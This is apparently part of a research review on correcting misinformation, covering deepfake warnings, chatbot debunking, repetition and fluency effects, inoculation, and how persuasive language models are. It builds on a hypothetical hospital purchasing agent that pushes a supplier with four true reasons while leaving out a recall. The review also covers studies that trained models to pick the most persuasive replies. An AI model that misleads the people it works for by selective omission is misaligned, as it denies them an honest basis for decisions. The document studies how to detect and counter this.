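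Some of these answers may not be mistakes. The official, his crime and the fake confession were all fictional, and viewers had almost nothing else to base an answer on. Some may have played along with the story instead of asking what a fake video can prove. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, though nobody's written explanation suggested it. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

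The warnings also did harm. Telling people that the real video was fake lowered their guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, so a false correction weakened a true message. The general warning made people more distrustful without making them more discerning, since it reduced guilt ratings for both videos but did not make people more likely to think that the one they had watched was fake. A notice on the hospital's approval form that "AI recommendations may be misleading" could similarly reduce trust in both good and bad recommendations.

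People also preferred evidence they could see for themselves. In all three experiments, those who judged the video fake mentioned flaws in the picture or sound more often than they mentioned the warning. In the third, 80% cited the video and 20% cited the warning. This is another reason for the second system to show the manager the recall notice itself.

A follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether deepfake warnings work better when the speaker's credibility is also attacked. It reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician at the wheel. In the first experiment she had either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that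 listeners trust foreign accents less. The Indian-accented version instead produced higher ratings of the politician's guilt, perhaps because British viewers found it harder to hear that the voice was artificial.

In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. The discrediting introduction lowered ratings of guilt more than the deepfake warning did. The warning had less effect when the introduction discredited her, probably because the video already had less influence. Together, the introduction and the warning only about halved the video's effect, compared with an unwarned group that heard her described as a doctor. Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers kept using the accusation because the story offered no other driver, much as the students who read about the warehouse fire were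 given no other cause for it.

In both sets of experiments, viewers received the warning before the video, so strictly speaking the experiments tested advance warnings, not corrections. If anything, this should have made the video easier to disregard, since viewers could discount it as they watched. The warning in the hit-and-run experiments was also less definite, describing the content only as "likely to be false", so some continued belief was reasonable.

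### Correcting people in conversation

A written correction can't respond to each reader's reasons for believing the claim. Costello and colleagues (2024) tested an AI chatbot that could. They asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, and the chatbot replied respectfully with counterarguments to those reasons. Belief in the theories fell by about a fifth, and the reduction lasted.

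*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that looked at why the conversations worked. They worked when the chatbot offered factual counterevidence and alternative explanations, but the effect disappeared when researchers told it to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. This agrees with the warehouse result and suggests that a second system's rebuttal is more likely to work if it can show evidence such as a recall notice.

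The drop of a fifth is hard to compare with the seemingly larger corrections in the 2017 meta-analysis, because conspiracy believers may have held their views for years, while the warehouse students had known about the paint for a few minutes. The drop also doesn't show how much influence the theory still had, because nobody knows what these people would have believed if they had never encountered it.

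Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations also teach people to spot falsehoods on their own. Over four weeks, 67 people attended three sessions. In each, they judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model), and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

With the chatbot, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99%. But their unaided judgment didn't improve. Accuracy at the start of a session was 7 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, which could be due to chance. Accuracy on the new items after the conversations fell by 15 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of that decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

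Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the chatbot, at least within a session, but they also raise fatigue as a possible explanation. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so it can't show how far accuracy would have fallen over a month of the same task without it. The evidence that people didn't improve is therefore stronger than the evidence that the chatbot made them worse.

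The large gains also depended on the chatbot being right. Before the study, Rani and colleagues tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. A chatbot that persuades people out of 81% of their wrong answers might also persuade them out of correct ones when it is mistaken, but the experiment barely tested for this. For the hospital, a persuasive second system helps only if it reads the files correctly. If managers don't learn to find omissions themselves, they are no better protected when the system misses one.

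In Rani and colleagues' study of chatbot conversations about fake news, people were much less accurate when the chatbot played devil's advocate (*r* = −0.56), while asking guiding questions was associated with better judgment afterwards (*r* = 0.29). But only six of the 48 cases in that analysis involved a devil's advocate, and the study tested many conversational strategies at once. The chatbot may also have behaved differently with people who were already struggling. These results justify an experiment that randomly assigns the second system's style of argument, but they are not yet enough reason for it to avoid opposition.

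### When there is nothing to retract

All of these experiments begin with false information, so the best outcome is for people to end up as if they had never seen it. The purchasing agent's four reasons are true, so returning the manager to her baseline would be the wrong goal.

The nearest thing to a false claim in the supplier case is the manager's own conclusion that there was nothing serious on the other side. The recall notice directly contradicts this conclusion, but the agent never stated it and so has nothing to withdraw. Corrections might work less well on beliefs that people have worked out for themselves. The 2017 meta-analysis suggests this, since people held on more firmly to claims when they had supplied their own reasons for them, but somebody else had still told them those claims.

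Other evidence suggests the manager's problem may be easier to correct than the warehouse students'. When Gehlbach and colleagues gave people the missing arguments about a school merger, residual influence was roughly zero, compared with 0.83 after the bare correction in the first warehouse experiment. This fits the mental-model prediction that a rebuttal works better when it only adds facts. But the two experiments measured different things. Gehlbach and colleagues asked for a recommendation, while Johnson and Seifert asked indirect questions, which detected influence that their direct question missed.

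An experiment could settle this by applying the warehouse method to a true but one-sided account. Managers would read the agent's four reasons, then the recall notice, and then answer questions such as how many spare pumps to keep or how often to inspect them. If they planned for fewer faults than managers who had read all six facts together, the framing would still be affecting their judgment, even if both groups rejected the supplier equally often.

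## Experiments on repetition and ease of reading

The purchasing agent's message might still influence the hospital manager after a rebuttal because it reads well, or because she has seen its claims several times. Language models easily write smooth prose, so if ease of reading had a strong effect on belief, a rebuttal with better facts could still fail to persuade her. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this effect by changing how easily people process a statement while keeping its meaning the same.

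### Making a statement easier without changing it

The most common method is repetition. People read a list of statements and later rate how true the statements on a second list seem. The second list mixes new statements with some repeated from the first. Experimenters choose statements that few people can judge with confidence. They can also swap the repeated and new statements between groups, so that differences in content cancel out. If the repeated statements then get higher ratings, the earlier exposure must be responsible. Psychologists call this increase the illusory-truth effect.

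In other experiments, researchers print a statement in colours that are easy or hard to read, or change its wording. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people judged unfamiliar sayings more accurate when they rhymed ("woes unite foes") than when they did not ("woes unite enemies"). According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to a feeling of ease than to its source, so they take it as a sign of truth whatever caused it. This is sometimes reasonable, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. So finding that people trust readable text doesn't by itself show that they are making a mistake.

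*That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first repetition experiments, run by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977). They asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", then had them judge a mixture of old and new statements two and four weeks later. People rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true.

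Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies of the illusory truth effect. They found an effect of *d* = 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, and about 0.5 when comparing repeated statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 182 studies and 31,184 people. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported significant results, which suggests that weaker results often go unpublished. After correcting for signs of this, Ye, Attali and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37. If the hospital manager's ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be about 7 points on the 100-point scale.

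The effect also lasts. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week or a month after they first read the statements, and found the effect at every interval. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and the more often people saw a statement, the truer they rated it. An agent that mentions the savings in every monthly report could make the savings claim more believable without adding any evidence.

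But most of these experiments used trivia, which people have little reason to examine closely. For news headlines, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at only 0.17. They suggest the headline format may make readers more cautious. A request to sign a five-year contract might do the same.

### Why knowing the answer does not fully protect people

Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh (2015) tested whether knowledge protects people from the effect of repetition. People who read that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots later found the claim more believable, even if they could name the skirt correctly when asked. A statistical model of their answers suggested that people sometimes judge a claim by how easy it feels to read, without consulting what they know.

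This would explain why the first task matters so much in the pooled studies. The average effect was 0.47 when people only read the statements at first, but 0.10 when they had to judge whether each one was true, perhaps because judging made them use their knowledge. The protection from judging the statements seems to wear off after about two days. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

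A hospital could apply this by asking the manager to mark each of the agent's claims as true, false or unchecked when she first reads it. She would know little about the supplier, but she might at least notice which claims she could not confirm.

In the supplier case, the agent's claims are true, so believing them more firmly is not a mistake. Repetition would do harm if it made the savings so familiar that they counted for more in her decision than a recall she had read about once. The illusory-truth experiments don't show whether this happens, because they measure how true a statement seems, not how much weight people give it.

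### Should a rebuttal avoid repeating the claim?

The second system normally has to mention a claim to correct it. If repetition makes claims seem true, the rebuttal could strengthen belief in the claim. Psychologists call this the familiarity backfire effect, which differs from the politically motivated backfire that Nyhan and Reifler reported.

The worry comes largely from an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. They gave people a flyer of "myths vs. facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, people misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine had become more negative. Researchers later advised teachers and journalists to repeat a false claim as little as possible when correcting it. Yet *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes the flyer study as the only clear demonstration of the effect.

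Later experiments used conditions that should have made a backfire more likely. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, people read corrections of claims they had never encountered, so the correction introduced the false idea. The corrections did not backfire, even after a week's delay, when people might remember the claim but forget that it was false. In a third experiment, people had reason to distrust the corrections. Their ratings showed no backfire, but their written answers did. People might also distrust a rebuttal from a system provided by the current pump supplier.

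The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues also suggests that repeating a claim is safe if people learn that it is false. The repetition effect was 0.43 when nothing at first exposure indicated whether a statement was true or false. The effect was −0.18 when statements were marked as false, meaning that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. It was most negative (−1.12) when people got feedback at the end of the first session, though that figure comes from only seven comparisons. The second system can therefore quote the agent's claim before answering it, which also shows the manager what it is disputing.

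### Easy prose in AI text

Smooth writing can explain AI's influence only if AI's writing is easier to read than people's, which it often is. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers who compared pairs of texts found the AI's version more readable about 70% of the time. But *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that AI explanations were harder to read than human ones and expressed less certainty.

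Where AI does make text easier to read, readers become more confident. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a randomised study of 4,563 people, those who read AI-simplified passages found them easier and felt surer of their answers to questions about them. Their answers were also more accurate, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited AI-written abstracts were more confident in the result, and how readable they found the text accounted for most of the difference. Reviewers accepted abstracts at similar rates whether the original draft was written by AI or a human.

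Neither study measured whether readers believed false claims. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, came closer by asking 81 people to judge true and fabricated summaries. When nothing showed which claims had support, readers could not reliably tell the two kinds of summary apart. They gave the true ones an average rating of 5.78 and the fabricated ones 6.28. Zhang and colleagues call this a "Fluency Trap". But all the summaries were fluent, so the experiment can't show that clumsier fabrications would have fooled fewer people. Readers may have lacked the knowledge to judge the summaries.

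Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* that ease of reading may explain why people in an earlier study were worse at spotting false tweets when an AI had written them, but they did not test this. In their experiments, rebutting the content of a one-sided AI article in favour of trickle-down economics substantially reduced the article's influence.

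### Confident tone and detail

A sentence can be easy to read and still express doubt, as "the pumps may reduce errors" does, but models often remove such doubt. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or simplify scientific and medical sentences. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. An agent that summarises a supplier's brochure could likewise overstate the certainty of a claim without inventing anything, and the second system could expose the change by quoting the original sentence.

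Belem and colleagues measured only the text, but Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, also measured its effect on readers. They passed texts through a chain of 100 AI rewrites and asked people to read either the original or the final version. For a cautiously worded text about artificial sweeteners, the average rating for how convincing it was rose from 3.28 to 4.32 on a 7-point scale, and credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42. Yet readers of the final version were no more willing to use sweeteners (2.93 for the original, 2.53 for the final version). The rewriting changed wording, tone and content together, so we can't tell from this study which of them made the text more convincing. The results suggest that text can seem more credible without changing what people intend to do.

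Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied tone and detail independently. They asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions on a 100-point scale before and after reading an AI's answer. Each answer came in six versions, combining little or much detail (citations, facts and statistics) with a hedged, neutral or emphatic tone.

On average, hedged answers moved people 10.6 points towards the AI's position, neutral answers 15.6 and emphatic ones 13.2. An answer that openly expressed doubt still had about two thirds of the effect of a neutral one, and words like "undoubtedly" added nothing. In the statistical model, more detail added 3.7 points, while a neutral tone added 5.8 and an emphatic tone 3.4 compared with a hedged one. More detail multiplied the odds that someone would reverse their view by about 2.4 (*e*<sup>0.87</sup>), slightly more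 than the 2.1 for a neutral tone (*e*<sup>0.76</sup>).

Even these effects are not purely stylistic. "I'm not sure" is information about how reliable an answer is, and a detailed answer contains more evidence. Experiments on persuasive models also suggest that providing more evidence is a source of their influence. The AI's factual answers were always correct in this experiment, so people who moved towards them were usually right to do so.

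But detail can mislead when the answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people generally overestimated a model's accuracy after reading its explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The content of an explanation also matters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that giving the case both for and against an AI's answer made people less likely to accept a wrong one, including people who could not solve the problem themselves. Four paragraphs on the new pumps' advantages may therefore affect the manager differently from two on the advantages and two on the recall.

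### Whether fluency dominates

The table sets typical effects of repetition beside those of arguments and corrections.

| What people received | What changed | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated statement (Ye and colleagues) | How true it seemed | 0.37 |
| A repeated headline (Ye and colleagues) | How true it seemed | 0.17 |
| A repeated statement they had already judged for truth (Ye and colleagues) | How true it seemed | 0.10 |
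| A correction of a false claim about science (Simmons) | Belief in the claim | 0.48 |
| A correction of misinformation (Walter and Murphy) | Belief in the misinformation | 0.75 |

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved attitudes to universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, nearly as much as the average effect of repetition. But it is probably harder to change someone's view of a policy than their rating of a trivia statement they have never thought about, so these figures are only a rough guide to whether argument or repetition has the stronger influence.

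Experiments that combine the two influences are more useful. Repetition raised belief when people had no other basis for judging a statement, but telling them the statement was false more than cancelled the effect of repetition. When Zhang and colleagues added a display of how much evidence supported each summary, readers rated true summaries 4.15 points above fabrications (*d* = 1.82), even though all the text was still fluent. The display was always correct, which a real one would not be.

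In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) found that their 212 participants believed false headlines more when they considered the accompanying AI images realistic. Learning that the headlines were false cut average belief from 4.14 to 2.13 out of 10, and realistic images did not make the correction less effective. The researchers did not vary realism themselves, so the link with initial belief may have other causes.

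These experiments therefore do not support the claim that ease of reading dominates people's judgments. It can tip a judgment when people know little and have no reason to look further, but information about whether a claim was true usually had more influence. A hospital can also remove much of any advantage in style that the agent's message has over the one about the recall by having the same model edit both for clarity before the manager reads them, provided that the model keeps their facts and expressions of doubt.

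## Experiments on warning and inoculating people beforehand

A colleague could also prepare the manager before the purchasing agent's message arrives, either by giving only a warning or by answering the message's likely arguments. Psychologists have studied both methods since the early 1960s, mostly to help people keep beliefs they already hold.

### The first inoculation experiment

McGuire and Papageorgis introduced inoculation theory in 1961. They studied cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone in a society accepts and almost nobody has heard challenged, such as the benefit of brushing one's teeth often. People hold such beliefs firmly but have no practice in defending them. McGuire compared these people to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy until first exposed to an infection.

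*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. For some truisms, participants first read a supportive defence, an essay giving only reasons to believe the truism. For others, they read a refutational defence, which raised some weak arguments against the truism and then answered them. Some truisms got no defence, for comparison. A few days later, participants read a strong attack on each truism and rated how true they thought the truism was. The refutational defence preserved belief best.

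According to the theory, this has two causes. The first is threat, the realisation that a belief is open to attack, which motivates people to defend it. Just encountering a counterargument can produce threat, as can an explicit forewarning. The second is refutational pre-emption, which gives people counterarguments along with answers to them. A supportive essay provides neither, and readers may find it obvious.

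Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students and two truisms, about the value of antibiotics and of investing in education. After the attack, belief fell by 2.22 points on a 15-point scale among students with no defence, 2.40 among those with a supportive defence and 1.40 among those who were inoculated. The inoculated group's advantage over the group with no defence was about 0.4 standard deviations. This is close to the advantage of about 0.43 over no treatment in Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis, which also found an advantage about half that size over a supportive defence.

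The benefit looks smaller if we ask where people ended up. Inoculated students already believed the truisms slightly less before the attack, perhaps because they had just read objections to them. They finished at 11.51, compared with 10.91 for students with no defence. Taking the latter group's starting point of 13.13 as the baseline, nearly three quarters of the attack's effect remained:

$$\frac{13.13 - 11.51}{13.13 - 10.91} \approx 0.73$$

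A hospital manager also has no long-held belief about infusion pumps to protect. But she might believe a supplier's safety record matters more than its prices, and a colleague could strengthen that belief before the agent writes to her. This helps only if the belief is right, because inoculation can protect a mistaken belief just as well.

### Arguments, techniques and sources

A colleague could inoculate the manager against a specific argument by explaining why a 12% saving might disappear if the hospital had to leave the contract early. The colleague could also teach her to recognize one-sided framing by showing her an obviously lopsided recommendation and asking what it leaves out, or discredit the source, for example by explaining that the agent's training rewarded only savings.

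Manipulation techniques are the most convenient target for inoculation because one lesson can cover many messages. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) developed five short videos about common techniques, such as emotionally manipulative language. More than 5 million YouTube users have seen videos from this project. Fransen and colleagues object that such training mainly helps people recognise manipulation. People may still be influenced by a message they recognise as misleading, whereas classic inoculation strengthens a particular belief.

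Attempts to discredit sources have had a similar problem. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) inoculated people against dubious experts. People then chose less news from unreliable sources, but the inoculation failed to neutralise the misinformation. When Spearing and colleagues explained beforehand why AI-generated text can be biased, people trusted such text less in general, but a misleading AI article influenced them about as much as before. The manager also can't avoid the source, because reading the agent's recommendations is part of her job.

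### Recognising manipulation and judging truth

Training someone to look for tricks could simply make them suspicious of everything, as opposing experts did with some mock jurors. To tell the two apart, researchers use signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators. It separates discrimination, the ability to tell two kinds of item apart, from response bias, a general tendency to give one answer. A standard measure of discrimination is

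$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of misleading items that a person flags, *F* is the share of fair items they wrongly flag, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. (This *d′* is not the standardised effect *d*.)

Suppose the manager flags 60% of misleading recommendations and 20% of fair ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. After training, she flags 70% of the misleading ones. If she also flags 28% of the fair ones, her *d′* is still about 1.1, so she has only become more suspicious. If she still flags 20% of the fair ones, her *d′* rises to about 1.4, so she has become better at telling misleading recommendations from fair ones.

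In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this method to earlier experiments with inoculation games and found that the games had generally made players more suspicious of all news without improving their ability to tell reliable from unreliable news. But in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved this ability without producing general distrust.

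The larger analysis is better evidence, but it does not settle the dispute. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group, so they could share a flaw, such as fake news that is unrealistically easy to spot. An independent team had found that inoculation made people more sceptical but no better at distinguishing true news from false. *Re-examining the bad news game* also found no evidence that the best-known inoculation game helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

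*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) reports five studies of inoculation against emotional manipulation, with 7,286 people. Inoculation helped people identify manipulative language, but it helped them distinguish true content from false only when researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers suspect that people often overlook accuracy when they read social media.

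*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation stressing accuracy made people slightly better, by about 0.11 standard deviations, at judging false statements that favoured delaying climate action. It did not make them better at judging the other kinds of statement.

An accuracy prompt would probably not help the manager much, because the agent's four reasons are all true. A useful prompt would have to ask her whether they are enough to justify a five-year contract, and these experiments did not test a prompt like that.

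### Warnings without arguments

Forewarning takes less work than inoculation because nobody has to write counterarguments. It might work because, according to Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), people interpret a persuader's tactic differently once they recognise it. They see a salesperson's compliment, for example, as part of the sales pitch. A warning could prompt the manager to read the agent's message as persuasion from the start.

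Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled experiments on forewarning and found that it generally made people more resistant to the message. But some people moved towards the persuader's position between the warning and the message, especially on topics that mattered little to them. One explanation is that they wanted to avoid feeling gullible if the message later persuaded them. A manager who cares little about pump suppliers might start to favour the new one as soon as she hears that a recommendation is coming.

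Warnings may also add little if people receive useful facts. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested messages about election fraud in the United States and Brazil. Their prebunking messages warned people about false claims and explained how officials keep elections secure. In a follow-up US study, they removed the warning from some messages. Scientific American reports that belief in false statements was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% among people who received the facts with a warning and 10.6% among those who received the facts alone. The difference between the last two groups was not significant, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bolstering Election Credibility in the US and Brazil*, so the facts seem to account for most of the reduction in false beliefs. One of the researchers suggested that a warning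 can make people sceptical of the message that contains it, particularly in a polarised setting.

For the hospital, this suggests that telling the manager how pump recalls work and where to find them would help more than telling her to be on her guard.

### AI-written prebunking before an election

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could produce prebunking material. They recruited 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article, both generated by GPT-4o. For the treatment group, the material presented and answered two false rumours, either about non-citizens voting or about errors in the voter rolls. The control group received AI-written material on other subjects, such as planning when to vote. Everyone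 then read two published articles promoting the rumours.

On a scale from 0 to 10, prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points compared with the control group. In a follow-up survey of 4,385 of the voters the week after the election, the difference was 0.20. These effects are small, but so was the effect of the articles, which raised the control group's agreement by only about 0.19. The prebunked group's agreement fell by about 0.13 from its starting level.

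Prebunking also reduced agreement with the rumours on the other topic, which it had not mentioned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 at follow-up. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to election rumours. But the study did not measure agreement with true claims about election problems, so people may instead have become readier to reject any claim of that kind. Their confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points, so they did not become more cynical about elections, although this gain was no longer reliable after the vote.

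The chatbot and the article reduced belief in the rumours by similar amounts. The article group was too small to detect a modest difference, but there was no sign that a hospital would need a chatbot rather than a page of text.

### How long the protection lasts

Most inoculation studies test people straight away, including 35 of the 42 in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, that followed people for about a month. Some people received a booster after 8 or 9 days. The table gives standardised effects compared with a control group.

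| Inoculation | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Game about six manipulation techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first week or so. People who read the same text again as a booster did better after 29 days than people who had read it once, but the difference was not statistically significant.

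The video experiment compared several boosters. The effect of 0.44 came from a video that reminded people how to spot manipulative language. A video that only reminded them of the danger of misinformation left the effect at 0.26, close to the 0.23 without any booster, and did not increase their motivation to defend themselves. Across the experiments, how much people remembered of the inoculation best predicted whether it still worked, and motivation mattered less. A hospital that trains its managers once a year should therefore not expect much protection by the summer, and a short reminder on the approval form would be a better option.

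### Before or after

Several experiments have directly compared prebunking with debunking. In two experiments reported in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, others alongside it, and others just afterwards. A week later, they judged the headlines again without tags. Compared with people who had never seen tags, those who saw them afterwards misclassified 25.3% fewer headlines, and those who saw them alongside misclassified 8.6% fewer. Tags shown beforehand increased errors by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other.

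Brashier and colleagues think the late tags worked as feedback, which was more memorable because people had just judged the headline themselves. But the tags contained no arguments, so this experiment shows when to deliver a verdict but not whether inoculation works better than rebuttal.

Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, tested fuller messages on 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Participants read a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some first read a warning about common misleading strategies, while others read a refutation of the article's claim afterwards. Both messages reduced agreement with the claim, but the refutation reduced it slightly more, with an odds ratio of 0.83, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The refutation also lowered the proportion of people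 willing to share the article approvingly by about 3 percentage points more than the warning did. Both reduced the article's credibility equally. The refutation's small advantage may come from its content instead of its timing, because it addressed the claim itself while the warning covered only misleading strategies.

*A comparison of prebunking and debunking interventions for implied versus explicit misinformation* (Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the supplier case by including literally true but misleading statements about fair trade. Both approaches helped, but debunking was generally more effective than prebunking. Spearing and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and concluded that the two are about equally effective. A rebuttal given afterward therefore seems to work at least as well as a warning given beforehand, and may work slightly better. Similarly, Poonsiriwong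 and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, found that only warnings during conversations with manipulative chatbots reduced compliance, while prebunking did not.

### The need to foresee the argument

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, made the same comparison much earlier, with the same kind of messages before and after the attack, and his results show when timing matters. He gave 168 students attacks on four health truisms in a single session. Some refutations answered the arguments used in the attack, and others answered different ones. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defence.

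| Defence | Arguments in the attack | Defence before attack | Defence after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation only | The ones refuted | 12.16 | 12.31 |
| Refutation only | New ones | 9.96 | 9.62 |
| Refutation and supporting reasons | The ones refuted | 11.51 | 12.19 |
| Refutation and supporting reasons | New ones | 11.25 | 11.66 |

Refuting the arguments the attack used removed nearly all of its effect, whether the refutation came before or after the attack. Refuting other arguments had no effect on its own. Someone who speaks after the attack has heard its arguments and can always answer them, but someone who speaks before it has to guess what they will be.

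Inoculation can sometimes protect people against arguments it did not cover. McGuire's earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between defence and attack, found resistance to new arguments. He suggested that people need time to think of their own reasons, although Maertens and colleagues found that protection starts to fade straight away. Komissarov (2026) notes in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that Banas and Rains also found this broader protection, and the results of the election trial suggest the same. But these results vary so widely that it is risky to rely on it.

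In the supplier case, a colleague could easily guess that the agent will mention price and delivery, but foreseeing what it will leave out is hard. Language models can easily write answers to hundreds of possible arguments, but Linegar and colleagues gave their model articles that already promoted the rumours, whereas the second system can't see the agent's message before it is written. If the second system has already found the recall in the files, it can tell the manager about it without preparing her for any particular argument.

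The purchasing agent could gain some of this protection for its own message by answering a minor complaint alongside its four reasons. In McGuire's experiment, combining supporting reasons with a refutation halved the effect of a later attack, even when the attack used new arguments. This could help explain why the two-sided talk in Lumsdaine and Janis's study held up so well against a reply. The protection may be weaker for the manager, because her impression of a supplier she has just read about is much weaker than a lifelong belief in brushing her teeth.

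## Measurements of how persuasive language models are

People wrote most of the one-sided messages in the experiments so far, but the purchasing agent is a language model. In studies comparing the two in text conversations, recent models changed people's opinions more than human experts did. A rebuttal may therefore have to undo a larger change in opinion when the one-sided message comes from an AI.

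### What the experiments measure

In most of these experiments, people rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discuss it by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. A control group gives the same ratings without a persuasive conversation, or chats with a model about something neutral. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Comparing the groups removes changes that would have happened anyway, for example because people think harder when they see a question a second time.

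An effect of 10 points means that average agreement was 10 points higher than in the control group. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of people may have moved by 50 while the rest did not move. Some researchers therefore also count how many people change sides.

These experiments measure how much a one-sided case changes people's views, which is the denominator of the residual-influence formula. They rarely include a group that hears both sides, so a large effect doesn't show that the model misled anyone.

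### Why information persuades

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) followed this plan with 19 models and 707 political issues. The study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, whose conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, close to the 12 points in the hospital manager's invented ratings.

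Larger models persuaded people more, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model's initial training, had a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

The researchers also used post-training to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For two open models, this added 2.3 points on average to an effect of 7.3, and the largest gain from post-training was 51%. Models that companies had already refined gained only about 0.6 points. Rewarding a purchasing agent for approvals would similarly select for persuasion.

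Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, 27% more, and worked better than six other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. In general, strategies that led the models to make more factual claims were more persuasive, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and his colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density.

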